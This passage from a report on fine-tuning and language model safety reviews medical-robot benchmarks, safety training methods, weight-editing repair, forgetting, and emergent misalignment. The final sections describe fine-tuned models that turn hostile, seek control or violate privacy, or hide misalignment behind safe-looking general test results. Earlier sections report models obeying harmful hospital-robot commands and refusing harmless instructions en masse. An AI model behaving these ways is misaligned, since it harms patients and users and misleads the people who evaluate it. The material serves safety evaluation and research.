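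Fine-tuning changes how a model phrases things, so a checker that works on the original model may misjudge the new one's replies and report a change in safety when only the punctuation has changed. Reading 20 of the supposed failures would expose this error. The checker can also miss a harmful answer if the reply begins with an apology.

### Medical models in control of a robot

Assistants increasingly act as well as answer, which makes it more important that they refuse harmful requests. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot that could move around a patient's room, pick things up and operate equipment. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. A judge model, GPT-5.4,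 counted a violation if the response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general-purpose models, so the researchers could compare each with its counterpart. Seven became safer, and the average violation rate across all 14 was 3.4 percentage points lower than that of their counterparts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

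| Medical family | General-purpose model | Violation rate compared with that model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Lower |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 | Lower |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 | Higher |
| Meditron3 | Llama 3.1 | Higher |
| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | Higher |
| Aloe | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | Higher |

Specialising in medicine therefore has no fixed effect on safety. The study doesn't separate the medical models by training method, so it can't show whether SFT alone does more harm than SFT followed by preference training.

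The choice of starting model mattered far more than medical training, which made an average difference of 3.4 points. Across all 72 models, the median violation rate was 72.8% for models with downloadable weights and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Every Llama model exceeded 60%. A hospital that has to keep patient data on its own computers will usually choose a model with downloadable weights.

The results also suggest that safety in conversation doesn't carry over to controlling equipment. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found that MedGemma 1.5 4B refused 99% of 466 unsafe medical questions in ordinary text. An earlier model of the same size, MedGemma 4B, had a violation rate above 80% when it controlled the robot. The difference in version probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The robot required commands in a fixed data format, and Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier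 evidence that models refuse less reliably when they have to write in one.

Reminding models to be responsible, both in their instructions and after each request, lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, MedGemma 4B refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make the robot useless.

### Training on safe demonstrations

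A team can also use SFT to teach safety directly by writing demonstrations of safe replies. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, compared this with several alternatives, including reinforcement learning. All the methods started from the same instruct models and a written safety policy.

Their own method trains a model to behave as if it had the policy in front of it. A stronger model first writes requests that would break the policy, and the researchers keep those where the policy changes the trained model's behaviour most. The model then answers each request without seeing the policy. A second copy of the model, which does see it, gives its own probabilities for every next token. Training minimises

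$$\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}, C)\right)$$

where $x$ is the request, $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is what the model has written so far and $C$ is the policy. The sum is zero when the model acts the same without the policy as the copy does with it. Like reinforcement learning, the method corrects answers the model wrote itself, but it needs neither a reward model nor demonstrations.

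The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general tests. The first column averages results over four sets of harmful requests, two of which disguise the request. The second column uses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests fully answered | Knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) | Mathematics (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.5% | 94.4% | 51.7% | 53.4% |
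| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| SFT on safe demonstrations | 8.0% | 81.6% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| GRPO with a policy-based reward | 7.5% | 82.0% | 50.7% | 52.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 51.3% | 54.2% |

SFT made the model about as safe as reinforcement learning (GRPO) did, and both made it refuse about the same number of harmless requests. But SFT reduced general ability more, lowering the model's mathematics score by 13 points, compared with one point for GRPO. On the two other models in the study, SFT again matched GRPO closely on safety and did worse on general ability. This is fairly good evidence that the harm from teaching safety by SFT is mostly to other skills, and that training on a model's own answers avoids much of it.

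Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies for medicine, law and finance. In finance, SFT lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered in full from 99.9% to 85.6%, and its score on FinanceBench from 42.0% to 35.3%. PolicyAlign kept these figures at 99.3% and 42.0% and was the safest method tested. In law, it cut the average harmfulness of replies to unsafe requests from 3.9 to 2.1 on a five-point scale, while the model still answered 98.5% of harmless requests. In medicine, it cut harmfulness from 1.75 to 1.10. The paper reports that SFT lowered medical exam accuracy from 58.9% to 46.0%, but the 46.0% may be a copying error, because it has the same digits as the SFT model's MMLU-Pro score.

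These SFT models were trained on safety demonstrations, not on a field's ordinary questions and answers, so the results don't show what happens to a banking assistant trained on fee questions. They do show that training the assistant on refusals afterwards to repair its safety can make it refuse harmless questions too. A bank would notice if its assistant refused one in seven of them.

### Restoring refusals without retraining

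*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that repairs the safety of a fine-tuned model by editing its weights directly. SPECTRA measures how the original instruct model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then adjusts a few weight matrices in the fine-tuned model so that harmful requests again produce the activity that leads to a refusal. The adjustment is small for harmless requests because it acts mainly on patterns that harmful ones produce.

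The evaluation covered five public models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The first two result columns show how often each model answered harmful requests in its own field.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests answered, before repair | After repair | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |
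| Llama 2 7B, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |

Four of the five models improved clearly. The change for the Llama finance model was only two of 142 requests, so it could be chance. Scores on questions from each field changed by at most about three points in either direction. The largest loss on a general test was five points, for the Gemma finance model.

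The false-refusal test was easy because it used 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A pharmacist's question about the lethal dose of a drug would be a much harder test. The researchers also tuned the strength of the repair separately for each model. Their comparison starts from the fine-tuned models, so it measures how much safety the repair added, not how much fine-tuning had removed.

This is still a promising option for a team that only uses SFT, because it needs no preference data or further training. But the team needs the weights of both models, which rules out models it can only fine-tune through a developer's service.

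Before the repair, all three Llama models refused all 100 general harmful requests but answered between 8% and 29% of the harmful requests in their own fields, so a general safety test would have missed these failures.

### General ability and the learning rate

SFT can also weaken skills unrelated to safety, much as it can make a model forget facts. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 points in general ability across the models tested. In one case, SFT raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about how to format them. A bank's assistant with this fault might calculate a repayment fee correctly but ignore a customer's request for an answer in two sentences.

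Such losses often come from training too aggressively, according to Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*. When they reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, the models kept much more of their general ability and did about as well in the target field.

For teams that want a better balance still, they propose token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which gives less weight to tokens the model finds unlikely. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the weight in its own implementation as

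$$w_t = \max\left(p_t^{1/\tau},\; 0.01\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability for the demonstration's token at position $t$, and $\tau$ is a typical loss in the current batch of examples. If $\tau$ is 1, a token with probability 1/2 gets half the usual weight, and a token with probability 1/100 gets a hundredth. Unlikely tokens cause the largest changes to the parameters, so giving them less weight limits the damage from fine-tuning.

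*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to work in Galician and compared its answers with the original model's. It found that the smaller learning rate has greater drawbacks than Lin and colleagues' summary suggests.

| Training | Win rate in Galician against the original | Change in instruction-following | Average change on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
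| Ordinary SFT | 89.0% | −25.1 points | −14.3 points |
| SFT, small learning rate | 77.5% | −0.1 points | −0.7 points |
| TALR | 77.5% | −3.5 points | −0.9 points |
| LoRA | 90.5% | −45.6 points | −13.4 points |

The small learning rate prevented nearly all of the loss, but also a good part of the gain in Galician. A second model lost only three points of its win rate, so the tradeoff is not always as large. LoRA damaged instruction-following the most.

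How much this matters depends on what the team wants the model to learn. Learning Galician requires a lot of new knowledge, and so does reciting a fee schedule from memory. TALR would give the fee very little weight, because the model can't predict a token like "2%". A small learning rate is more likely to be enough for an assistant that reads the fee from a document, and it takes a team almost no effort to try.

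### Wrong advice in the demonstrations

The studies so far used mostly correct demonstrations, but training on incorrect ones can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

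*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to advice. GPT-4o wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, more so than fine-tuning on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is worrying for domain teams because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

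*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets don't produce comparable misalignment, so the wrong content is responsible rather than fine-tuning itself. The type of error also affects how models misbehave. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

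Mixing ordinary data into fine-tuning on bad advice weakens the misalignment it causes. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models trained on half bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and half normal conversation. Only one, a Qwen3-8B model trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. But the misalignment may only be hidden. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work in which diluting the data, or training on harmless data afterwards, made models look safe on general tests while they stayed misaligned on prompts resembling the bad examples, which for a bank's assistant would be customers' questions about money.

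A real team's data would contain far fewer errors than this. When Bolton and colleagues had experts review a sample of their railway-safety demonstrations, about 5% needed major changes. None of these experiments tested a share that low, so a few honest mistakes may only teach the model a few wrong answers. The risk is greater when one faulty source supplies much of the data, such as a large model that wrote thousands of answers from an outdated policy. A team that relies only on SFT has no later training stage that might penalise those answers, so checking the demonstrations is its main protection.

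### What to measure again after fine-tuning

Evaluators should run every test on both the instruct model and the fine-tuned model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that testing only the fine-tuned model confuses faults it inherited with faults that fine-tuning caused. Both models should be tested with the same prompt, retrieved documents and output format as the customer-facing assistant, since the robot results suggest that changing the format can weaken refusals.

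A safety test needs harmful requests from the team's own field as well as general ones. A bank might include requests for help deceiving an account holder or hiding the source of money. The test also needs harmless questions that sound similar, such as how to recognise a scam, and the team should report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately. Staff should read a sample of the replies automatically scored as refusals and a sample of the rest.

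The number of test requests limits what the results can prove. If the assistant refuses all $n$ harmful requests in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. An assistant that refuses 100 out of 100 could therefore still fail about 3% of the time. An average rise like the one Paramkusham found would be hard to detect by testing a single model on 200 requests.

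Tests of general ability should cover instruction-following, arithmetic and any languages that customers use. The team should also repeat its abstention tests, with the relevant passage removed from some questions, because fine-tuning only on answered questions made Katerenchuk and colleagues' banking model almost stop declining to answer.

The team has to repeat these tests each time it retrains the model. *GAIN* (2026) adapted a model to eight kinds of text in turn, using LoRA at a learning rate that had caused almost no forgetting in a single round. After the eighth round, average forgetting had reached 10.2%. A bank that fine-tunes last quarter's assistant on this quarter's questions should therefore compare the result with the original instruct model, because a comparison with the previous version could miss a slow decline.
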